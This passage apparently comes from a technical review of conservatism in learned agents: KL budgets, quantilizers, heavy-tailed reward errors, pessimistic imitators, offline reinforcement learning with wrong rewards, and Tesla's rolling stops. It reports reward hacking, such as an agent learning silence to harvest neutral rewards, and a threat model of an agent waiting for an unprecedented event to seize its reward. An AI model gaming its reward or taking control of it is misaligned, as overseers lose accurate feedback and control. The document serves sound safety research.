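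The researchers first tried the usual penalty per token but could not find a weight that worked. At lower weights, the penalty stopped restraining the agent once it found a strategy with a high enough reward, and at higher weights the agent never learned anything. They therefore built the limit into the agent's network, so that its total divergence over an episode could not exceed a set budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because its reward was much lower than the others'.

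With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually gave an empty reply, which counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. Silent exchanges also use few tokens, so more rewards fit into an episode. The agent switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, the budget was too small to make silence reliable, but the agent used almost all of it trying and partly succeeded.

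The agent's first few empty turns diverge sharply from the base model, Mixtral. After that, Mixtral predicts that the pattern will continue, so further silence adds little divergence. When the researchers doubled the length of the episodes to 512 tokens and kept the total divergence budgets the same, empty turns remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. The smaller divergence per token did not make the agent behave more like the base model.

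GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the agent named first, with margins of error between 2 and 5 points:

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3 | 29.0 |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7 | 14.3 |

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent has moved further from the human data than from the base model, but this is a guess because they did not examine those data. Web text may include blank worksheets and templates with nothing after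 the speakers' names, and Mixtral could have learned the pattern from those.

The experiment also leaves out important parts of the theorem. It has no unprecedented event, and the agent did not search for an optimal policy after one. Cohen and colleagues concede that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so they have not confirmed that nearly optimal policies are simple in practice. They also acknowledge that both Mixtral and their training method were too weak to show the full failure. They did show that an agent can use a modest budget to redirect an imitator into a simple pattern, which the imitator then largely sustains itself.

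### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits the probability of each action separately. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes an agent that ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 0.01, the agent chooses from the top 1 per cent, weighting each action by how often it occurs in the trusted distribution.

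This rule can multiply the probability of an action by at most 1/*q*. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times the harm from choosing at random from the trusted distribution, even if nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful. With *q* at 0.01, a harmful action with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 has a probability of at most 1 per cent. If the base rate is 5 per cent, the limit is 500 per cent, which is meaningless because no probability can exceed 100 per cent. The guarantee is useful only for harms whose base rate is much lower than *q*.

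For those harms, it is far stronger than a KL budget of the same size. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, from its base distribution. Another agent with a budget of 4.6 nats could use all of it to raise the probability of one bad action from 1 in 10,000 to about 57 per cent.

The bound weakens when an agent quantilizes each decision separately. Some harms require a particular combination of actions, and three decisions at *q* = 0.01 can make such a combination a million (100³) times as likely. An agent can avoid this by quantilizing whole plans, but it must then find the best 1 per cent of all plans. MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. When the base model imitates people, the bound depends on the imitator's probabilities, which may differ from people's.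 If people never take an action but the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000, the quantilizer may take it 1 per cent of the time.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on the direction of the reward's errors. The guarantee holds if the stated reward can overestimate an action's true value by any amount but underestimate it only by a limited amount. If it can also underestimate the value by any amount, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

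Carey then gave agents misleading rewards in three games. In one, a hopping robot received a reward for leaning forward, although its real task was to stay up and move forward. Agents trained to maximise the stated reward exploited it in all three games, and the quantilizers outperformed them. The quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving game and in video pinball. Pinball was the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey's agents learned from a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations and only approximated a true quantilizer, so the results are only a weak test of the guarantee.

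*Best-of-N sampling*, a common way to use reward models, has a similar bound. The system draws *N* responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest score. A response can be returned only if it is drawn, so its probability of being returned is at most *N* times its base probability. But *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which the true reward rises with stronger selection up to a threshold and then falls. Every response still comes from the base model, but selection favours those whose quality the reward model overestimates.

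### Rare errors with enormous rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail even with a perfect base policy. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The failure depends on how often the reward model makes extremely large errors. An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error larger than *t* falls more slowly than any exponential function of *t*, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

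Suppose the reward overestimates a response by more than *t* with probability 1/*t*³. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion responses. If the policy raises their frequency to 1 in 1,000, it adds at least 10 points to its average reward, with a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.02 nats. Raising the frequency of errors above a million to 1 in 100,000 adds the same 10 points with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. By producing ever larger and rarer errors more often, a policy can reach any average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

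"Catastrophic" here means only that the reward can rise enormously without the policy becoming more useful. When the true value of responses is light-tailed, a policy that barely diverges from the base policy is about as useful on average. The theorem does not show that training will find a policy with such high reward and so little divergence, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence will both keep growing.

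They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the penalty increases the true value without limit. Independence is essential, even when every error is light-tailed. In one of their examples, true value follows a bell curve, and the reward is accurate for very good and very bad responses but has large errors for middling ones. The highest scores then go mostly to middling responses whose errors happen to be large and positive, so selecting strongly for high scores does not improve true value.

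Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, using up to 30,000 sequences of text for each test, and found the scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would have diverged from the base model by 13.35 nats and raised average reward by less than 0.03 points, so the errors they found were not worth exploiting. They could not search every sequence, and light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

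Earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that strong optimisation against a reward model lowers true performance. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on the true value, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does. A 2026 follow-up, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agrees that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. Its experiments therefore use artificially heavy-tailed rewards to study a penalty based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures related to KL divergence.

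### Is the penalty still needed?

Some developers have stopped using the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training models to reason at length, drops it because such models are supposed to move far from where they started. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other. A reward limited to two values cannot have heavy-tailed errors, though a model might still find an unintended way to earn it.

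Other methods build caution into the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to avoid overestimating responses. A policy trained with this model and no KL penalty moved far from the base policy and still performed well. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the estimated reward of responses that are unusual for the base model. This resembles likelihood-based caution because it depends on a score of how unusual a response is.

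*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method that steers training towards policies whose objective changes little when their weights change slightly, because reward models tend to be more accurate for such policies. The method did better than a KL penalty in a range of language-model tests, including one in which the policy could otherwise learn to fool the model grading its mathematics.

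In image generation, *GARDO* (2025) finds that KL penalties prevent reward hacking but often slow learning and discourage the model from finding new high-reward images. In *iADD* (2026), a KL penalty also made reward hacking less severe but performed worse than the paper's own method. Researchers promoting a rival method ran most of these comparisons, so the size of each advantage is uncertain. Still, the results give good reason to think that a KL penalty reduces reward hacking in current systems, and that staying close to the base model is not the only way to reduce it.

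None of these tests involves an agent that could gain from waiting for an unprecedented event and then taking control of its reward, so they neither confirm nor refute Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose keeps the KL limit and changes the base policy. It uses an imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which deliberately underestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take each action. At every step, the imitator does the following:

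1. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by their current weight.
2. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
4. It chooses an action with these probabilities. Where the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

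Suppose two models remain. One gives probability 1 to the cleaners mopping the floor, and the other gives 0.7 to mopping and 0.3 to unplugging the server. The imitator mops with probability 0.7, asks for help with probability 0.3 and never unplugs the server.

If the true model of the demonstrator is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Lower base probabilities can only increase the KL cost, so

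KL(new policy ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(new policy ‖ demonstrator).

A budget that limits the left side therefore also limits the right side. An ordinary imitator cannot guarantee this. If the demonstrator would never take an action, taking it incurs an infinite penalty. The same argument rules out the program that switches its behavior after an unprecedented event, because the true model never makes that switch. An agent with this base policy must be able to decline to act, since the imitator may give every action a probability of zero.

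The probability that the true model stays among those kept is at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is the true model's starting weight. If *w* is one in a million, setting α to one in 100 million makes this probability at least 99 per cent. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that requests for help become rare, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over all time.

They illustrate this with a simulated travel agency. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, choosing four features for each restaurant, such as whether it has a Michelin star. The imitator starts with about half a million models of the demonstrator's habits. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4 per cent of the recommendations. No client left in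 any of the runs.

The proven limits are much weaker than this performance. With the example's settings and equal starting weights for all the models, the theorem would allow the imitator to ask for help at every step for about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps. Another theorem bounds the probability of events that the demonstrator would rarely cause. With the same settings, it is informative only if the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event is below about e^(−6 × 10¹⁶), so for practical purposes it covers only events the demonstrator would never cause.

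Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge two further weaknesses. The true model must be among those the imitator considers from the start, which is unrealistic when the demonstrator is human. Designers must also estimate the true model's starting weight to choose α.

Cohen and colleagues could not test the remedy in their own experiment because nobody has a tractable version for systems as large as language models. They suggest that an ensemble of separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible ones. But where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this unless a strong argument shows that the ensemble covers every important possibility. If all the models in the ensemble make the same mistake, their agreement will never trigger a request for help.

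They also accept that any KL limit may hold back a system that could otherwise far exceed human performance, and that people would have to stay available to answer its requests. Even a faithful version would protect only against actions the demonstrators never take. It could still copy their harmful habits, and a reward that favoured those habits could make them more common.

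## Learning from recorded data with the wrong reward

An agent that stays close to its recorded data can behave well even when its reward is wrong, provided the data favour good behaviour. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in recorded data with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. Many agents trained on these data still performed the original task, and some did better than agents trained on the true reward.

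One task was to make a simulated one-legged hopper move forward as fast as possible without falling. The true reward favors staying upright and moving fast, so the negated reward penalizes both. In one dataset, the recorded hopper stayed up for an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000. An agent trained on that data with the negated reward stayed up for 998.

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents on 15 datasets of moving robots, 15 of robot-arm tasks and 16 from a safety benchmark. The table gives scores for the ATAC algorithm on five of the moving-robot datasets, on a scale where random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, and "medium-replay" data from many policies of varying quality.

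| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

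The robot-arm results were also mixed. With the negated reward, ATAC inserted a peg in 92 per cent of attempts, compared with 58 per cent for imitation. It opened a drawer in 69 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for imitation.

### The lava and the key

To explain these results, Li and colleagues use a 5 × 5 grid with a key and lava. The agent has 20 steps and earns 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other action. The data consist of 100 identical episodes in which the agent takes the best route to the key and 400 identical episodes in which it touches lava. A recorded episode stops when the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key stays there for the remaining steps.

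The agent learns with PEVI, an algorithm that works backwards from the last step:

1. If the data contain an action in a given state at that step, its value is the recorded reward plus the value of the next state, minus a penalty that shrinks as the number of recordings grows.
2. If the data do not contain the action, it gets a value lower than any recorded future could have.
3. In each state, the agent chooses the action with the highest value.

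This is *pessimism*, assuming the worst about outcomes that the data do not cover. The data contain no actions after the agent touches the lava, so PEVI assigns the lowest possible value to what follows and carries that value back to the actions that lead there. Only the episodes that go to the key last all 20 steps, so the agent goes to the key with the true reward and with all three wrong ones. Each time it earns a true return of 0.92, the best possible. An imitator copies the more common route into the lava and gets −1.19.

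The most common behaviour in this grid was harmful, and the agent avoided it because the recordings stopped at the lava. If the researchers had let the recordings run for all 20 steps, both routes would have stayed within the data. With a reward of zero, PEVI would then choose the lava route, which has four times as many recordings and so half the penalty. With the negated reward, the lava route would earn 1.19 and the key route −0.92.

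### Staying inside the data in the long run

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the following problem, where μ(*s*, *a*) is the data distribution and *r̃* is the reward in the data, right or wrong:

maximise the expected discounted total of *r̃*, while never reaching a pair with μ(*s*, *a*) = 0.

This constraint arises without anyone programming it, because a pessimistic algorithm looks for a policy that does well under every reward function that agrees with *r̃* on the data, including functions with an enormous penalty everywhere else. If rewards are never below −1 and the discount is 0.99, the worst recorded future is worth −100. ATAC's settings let the estimate for an unrecorded future fall to −200, so any recorded future can look better than an unrecorded one.

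Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct". Like a Lyapunov density model, it accounts for what follows the next action. But the theoretical constraint is on support rather than density, so an action that appears in one recording in a million is as permissible as one that appears in all of them.

The constraint produces good behaviour only if the data have *positive data bias*. A dataset is 1/ε-positively biased for a given set of wrong rewards if every policy that solves the constrained problem with any of those rewards has a true value within ε of the best possible. A policy that solves the problem only approximately may lose a little more. When ε is small, staying within the data is almost enough to do the task well.

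Data from a perfect expert have a positive bias, because copying the expert is the only way to stay within the data. Data from poor policies can have it too, if someone stops each recording when things go wrong, so that longer recordings show better behaviour. But an expert who occasionally makes a terrible move can produce data without this bias, because the terrible move is also in the data.

The main theorem assumes positive bias, data that cover everything an optimal policy would do, and some technical conditions. With high probability, the learned policy then has two guarantees:

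- Performance: best true value − learned policy's true value ≤ ε + O(ι)
- Safety: (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(the agent has left the support by step *t*) ≤ ι

Here γ is the discount, and ι shrinks towards zero with more data and more pessimism. The safety guarantee does not depend on positive bias, but it limits only departures from the data and gives little weight to late ones. With γ at 0.99, a departure from the support at step 500 adds only 0.0066 to the sum, so an agent that always leaves at that step would satisfy a limit of 0.01.

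### Safe if the recorded states are safe

Li and colleagues use the theorem to show that if the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within those states, the agent will visit only safe states with high probability, whatever its reward. They consider this a mild requirement because an engineer can delete unsafe states from the data, so the people or policies that produced it need not have been safe.

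However, the engineer has to know which states are unsafe. Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the moments when the hopper and the walker fell, because otherwise an agent could have stayed within the data by falling. On recordings of a hopper acting at random, ATAC kept the hopper up for 79 steps with the true reward and the falls left in, and for 959 steps with the negated reward and the falls deleted. With the true reward and the falls deleted, it kept the hopper up for 567 steps, so the deletion probably accounts for much of the difference.

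For the robot arms, the researchers ended each recording when the arm succeeded and marked the last state as final. They acknowledge that the original task, in which every recording lasts 500 steps, generally produces no positive bias. They also used the true score to choose how pessimistic most of the algorithms should be for each dataset and reward, which an engineer who had only the wrong reward could not have done.

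Li and colleagues tested the safety condition on SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots incur costs for unsafe behaviour. They deleted every transition with a cost and trained two similar algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, on the rest. A normalised cost of at most 1 counts as safe. ATAC was safe on 9 of the 16 tasks and PSPI on 6. The best specialised safety method for each task, which learned from the full data with cost labels, was safe on 7.

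So ordinary algorithms can compete with specialised ones after someone has removed the unsafe data. But on the four circling tasks, ATAC's cost was between 2.8 and 6.0 even though no costly transitions remained in its data. Those agents presumably behaved in ways the data did not cover, perhaps because no safe policy could stay within the data. The benchmark agents also learned from the true reward, so their results do not show that an agent with a wrong reward would be equally safe.

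### When the data do not favour good behaviour

The data for the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, have no positive bias, because its episodes never end early and every recording lasts 1,000 steps. The medium-expert recordings have scores from 0 to nearly 100, and an agent can stay within the data by copying any of them. With the negated reward, ATAC stayed close to the data but learned to do the task worse, scoring 41.0 compared with 67.9 for plain imitation.

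The medium-replay data for the hopper also contain many ways to stay upright. ATAC scored less than half as much with the negated reward as with the true one, but it still kept the hopper upright for 910 steps on average. The agent learned from the data to avoid falling, but not to move well. Li and colleagues conclude that collecting more varied data can make an agent more dependent on a correct reward.

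Some failures have a different cause. CQL, a widely used offline algorithm, scored 81.4 on the medium walker data with the true reward and 2.0 with a reward of zero. But it scored only 2.1 with the true reward after the falls were deleted from the data, so the wrong reward was not the main problem. Li and colleagues suspect that training became unstable without signals that an episode had ended.

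They also warn that the bias in real data may conflict with what the user wants, and then even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour. They mention gender and racial biases, which an engineer cannot easily correct by relabelling the data with a different reward.

The cleaning robot that props open fire doors shows why. Suppose an engineer adds a penalty for every open fire door, but all the recordings show cleaners leaving the doors open. The recordings don't show what happens when a door is closed, so a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm rates closing it worse than leaving it open, however large the penalty. The robot then ignores a good reward because of the same constraint that made the hopper ignore a bad one. The theorem gives no guarantee here, because the data do not include what an optimal policy would do. Even if a few cleaners had closed the doors, the robot would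 need a correct reward to prefer closing them.

### Adding information about harm

Three methods from 2026 supply information about safety that frequency cannot provide. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* puts this information into a behaviour policy, which it assumes visits only safe states. Designers can build this policy by listing the unsafe actions by hand, imitating a trusted controller, or fitting it to recordings with every unsafe state removed. For a discrete set of actions, the final policy has the same form as a language model trained with a KL penalty, with the behaviour policy as the base policy and an action's estimated value, *Q*, in place of the reward. The method first smooths the behaviour policy so that every action has some probability. If the smoothing spreads 4 per cent of the probability evenly over four actions, a forbidden action starts at 1 per cent, and an overestimated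 *Q* can raise that probability. When the agent gathers its own data, it uses the unsmoothed policy, so smoothing does not make training less safe.

The method learned to cross a small frozen lake better than its behaviour policy did. In a pole-balancing task, it usually kept the pole closer to upright than rival methods with similar returns did. It performed poorly when it had to estimate a policy for continuous actions from recordings, and the paper attributes this to errors in the estimate.

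Deleting unsafe recordings also discards information about where the danger is. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, keep the collisions and label them. Their robot uses a laser scanner to cross cluttered rooms. It learns the values of states and actions from both successful runs and collisions, with a penalty for each crash. It copies actions only from the successful runs, giving more weight to actions with higher estimated values.

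The dataset had 200,000 samples, nine from successful runs for every one from a collision. These are the average results in three simulated rooms:

| Training method | Collided (%) | Succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions used only for estimating values | 10.9 | 85.3 |
| Offline learning from successes only | 12.3 | 83.3 |
| Imitation of successes | 13.1 | 82.2 |
| Offline learning from both, mixed together | 14.8 | 80.8 |

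The labels seem to help, but the advantage over learning from successes alone is only 1.4 points, less than the reported variation in either result. Mixing the two kinds of data gave the most collisions, even though that method also received a penalty for each crash. Wang and colleagues argue that collision data show which regions are dangerous but contain no actions worth copying.

The shielding method of Galesloot and colleagues can block an action however often it occurs in the data. It needs a list of unsafe states, a list of target states and a map of which transitions are possible. It learns the probabilities of those transitions from the recordings:

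1. For each action, it estimates the probability of each outcome and puts a margin of √(ln(2/δ)/2*N*) around it, where *N* is the number of recordings and δ is the permitted chance of error.
2. It assumes the worst probabilities within those margins and calculates the best achievable chance of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state.
3. It blocks the action unless that chance is greater than 1 − θ, where θ is the tolerated risk.

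Let δ be 0.001 and θ be 0.2, and suppose each action leads either to an unsafe state or directly to a target. An action that failed in 30 per cent of 10,000 recordings has a margin of about 2 points, so the shield blocks it as dangerous. An action that failed in 5 per cent of 100 recordings has a margin of nearly 20 points, so the shield blocks it for lack of evidence. After 1,000 recordings with the same failure rate, the margin falls to about 6 points and the shield allows the action.

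Galesloot and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded versions of two offline algorithms on four simulated tasks, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a simplified Pacman game, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run. In a frozen lake task, shielded agents trained on little data avoided the holes but also failed to reach the goal.

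The shield checks each action without counting the risks the agent has already taken. Suppose an agent can repeatedly take a detour that has a 5 per cent chance of ending in a hole and otherwise returns the agent to a place from which it can safely reach the target. With enough data, a shield with θ = 0.2 allows the detour every time, but an agent that takes it 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of falling into the hole.

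## Driving systems trained on drivers who break the rules

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software provides a real case of a common habit that breaks a rule. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes on ordinary roads while a human driver supervises. American traffic law requires a full stop at a stop sign, but many drivers only slow down and roll through.

### A rolling stop written by hand

Tesla's first rolling stops did not come from imitation. In October 2020 the company sent a software update to the drivers who were testing FSD, and the update included a "rolling stop" function that its engineers had designed. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car would pass through an intersection at up to 5.6 mph without stopping if it met seven conditions:

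1. The driver had enabled the function.
2. Every approach to the intersection had a stop sign.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
6. Visibility was good enough.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Otherwise the car came to a complete stop. In January 2022, after two meetings with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with another update. The company accepted that rolling through might increase the risk of a collision but knew of no crashes or injuries, so the case is much clearer evidence of lawbreaking than of harm.

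A larger recall followed in February 2023, covering 362,758 cars. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), Tesla wrote that FSD could "infringe upon local traffic laws or customs" in four rare situations. These involved lights that had been yellow for some time, the length of the pause at stop signs, changes in the speed limit, and driving straight on from a turn-only lane. Krisher (2023) reported in *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* that NHTSA had found in its own tests that FSD created an unreasonable risk because it did not follow traffic laws well enough. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but carried out the recall. It reported no cause for the behavior, although it had explained the 2022 function condition by condition.

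### A rolling stop learned from video

In August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, broadcast a drive through Palo Alto with Ashok Elluswamy, the head of its driving-software team, to demonstrate version 12 of FSD. Version 11 contained more than 300,000 lines of C++ code, and Musk said that version 12 had "basically none of that", according to *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023). Version 12's neural networks had learned to mimic human drivers from videos recorded by Tesla cars, and it had no line of code for stopping at stop signs.

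At one stop sign the car slowed, drove over the painted stop marker and continued without stopping. Elluswamy said that in the data Tesla had analysed, only 0.5 per cent of people stop at stop signs. Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey them because regulators insisted. If the version shown had already been trained this way, the training had not fully worked.

The 0.5 per cent figure is uncertain because Kothari gives no sample size and doesn't define a stop. Counting a car that creeps at 0.3 mph as stopped could change the result greatly. The figure also averages over busy and empty intersections, and drivers presumably stop far more often when another car is crossing. But even if the true figure were several times higher, full stops would still be unusual.

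### What a likelihood threshold does at a stop sign

Suppose a safety rule blocks any action that fewer than 1 per cent of the recorded drivers took in the same situation. With Elluswamy's figure, the rule blocks the lawful action and allows the unlawful one:

| Action | Share of recorded drivers (%) | Lawful? | Verdict at a 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop fully | 0.5 | Yes | Blocked |
| Roll through | 99.5 | No | Allowed |

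A threshold of 0.1 per cent would allow the full stop, but also anything else that at least one driver in 1,000 does at a stop sign, which might include crossing at full speed. The threshold also would not make the car more likely to stop. If the car copied the drivers' frequencies, it would stop fully at one sign in 200.

Softer forms of caution allow the full stop but discourage or limit it. Under a KL penalty, a policy that always stops fully incurs ln 200, or about 5.3 nats, at every sign, compared with 0.005 nats for a policy that always rolls through. Designers can overcome this by explicitly rewarding full stops. With β at 0.1, one extra point of reward for a full stop raises its probability from 0.5 per cent to about 99 per cent. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 is more restrictive because it can multiply an action's probability by at most 100. Even if its designers ranked the full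 stop above every other action, the car would fully stop at only half the signs.

These calculations treat the full stop as a single category. A density model that scores exact speeds can give a different result, depending on how finely the software records them. Suppose the drivers who roll through have minimum speeds spread evenly between 0 and 10 mph, a density of about 0.1 per mph. If the software records speed in steps of 0.01 mph, the full stops all fall in the lowest step and raise its density to about 0.6 per mph, six times the density elsewhere. With steps of 0.5 mph, the lowest step is only about a tenth denser than the others. A density threshold might therefore allow the full stop, but only because of the resolution of the recordings, not because the law requires it.

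### Investigations since 2025

In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by Teslas using FSD. The investigation covers about 2.88 million cars. NHTSA's *PE25012 Open Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. Most of the reports concern cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light and hit other vehicles. At least some of these cars had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there.

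These violations are poor evidence that the software copied bad habits. Few drivers wait at a red light and then drive through it, or turn into oncoming traffic, so a system that reproduced common behaviour would rarely do either. It is at least as plausible that the software misread the signal or the lane markings, and some drivers complained that the car did not detect and display the correct signal. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that investigators suspected a bad decision because some cars had already stopped for the light. NHTSA drew no such conclusion when it opened the case. The software might also have misapplied a lawful habit, since drivers stop and then go at stop signs. Familiar objects can mislead a learned system when they appear in an unusual combination.

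By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from manufacturers and four media reports. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla to identify the causes and extended the inquiry to violations at railway crossings. For each crash, Tesla had to supply a timeline, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, showing how the software classified the signals and signs, whether it classified them correctly, and what it planned to do next. This record could show whether the software misread a red light or recognised it and drove through anyway. To trace the second kind of error to imitation, investigators would also need to know what drivers in the training data did in similar situations.

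NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to provide part of its response. By April the two sides had held a series of meetings, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). On 2 September, Sina reported that the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the earliest stage of a defect investigation, and that NHTSA had not ordered a recall. NHTSA's *PE24031 Close Resume* upgraded a separate investigation, of FSD in poor visibility, to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a potential recall. That investigation concerns whether the system detects and responds to those conditions, so it has little bearing on learned habits.

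Speeding is more plausibly learned by imitation because so many drivers do it. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *DP26010 Open Resume* (2026) estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents, three of them from social media, and no crashes. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) calculates that the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition. A formal investigation will begin only if the agency grants it.

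A robotaxi that had learned to speed past schools from human drivers would look the same on video as one that had missed the speed limit sign. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) cites a Belgian safety group's finding that Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits. Waymo, the leading robotaxi operator, has drawn similar complaints, and NHTSA is investigating it over cars that failed to slow or stop fully for school buses.

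None of these regulatory documents establishes that imitation caused a violation. The evidence that FSD learned to break a rule from human drivers is limited to stop signs and consists of what Tesla executives said during a demonstration.

### Tesla's case that its cars are safer

Tesla maintains that cars using FSD crash less often than cars driven by people. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its request for exemptions from European rules on driver assistance, compares FSD with Teslas driven manually with active safety features. With FSD, the rate of major collisions was 40 to 69 per cent lower, depending on the type of road, and that of minor collisions was 48 to 59 per cent lower.

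A driving system can crash less often than human drivers and still have their bad habits. Many crashes follow a lapse, such as a glance at a phone, that is rare in any one driver's recordings. A system that learns what drivers usually do is unlikely to copy such lapses, but it could still copy common violations, such as rolling through stop signs.

The collision rate in this comparison also reflects the human driver, who supervises FSD and can correct its mistakes. In *Tesla recall highlights more widespread issue with partial automation* (2023), David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, said that fully attentive drivers could prevent the behaviour that led to the 2023 recall. He added that people who regularly use partial automation often treat their cars as fully self-driving.

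Drivers also choose when to switch FSD on. Critics cited by Sina say drivers use it mostly on simple roads such as highways, which makes a comparison with all driving invalid. In its dossier, Tesla partly addresses this objection by comparing highways with highways and local streets with local streets. But Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or scene complexity, and it describes its results as observational associations rather than causal estimates. According to Sina, NHTSA is separately examining whether Tesla's crash reports were complete.

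Tesla's European road tests avoid some of these problems but are too small to show much about serious crashes. Tesla engineers drove about 793,000 miles with FSD in eight countries and recorded no collisions due to the system's performance. Sina reports that, by Tesla's own worldwide count, cars using FSD have one major collision every 5.3 million miles. At that rate, the expected number of major collisions in the European tests would be 0.15. Even at five times that rate, the engineers would have had a 47 per cent chance of seeing none.

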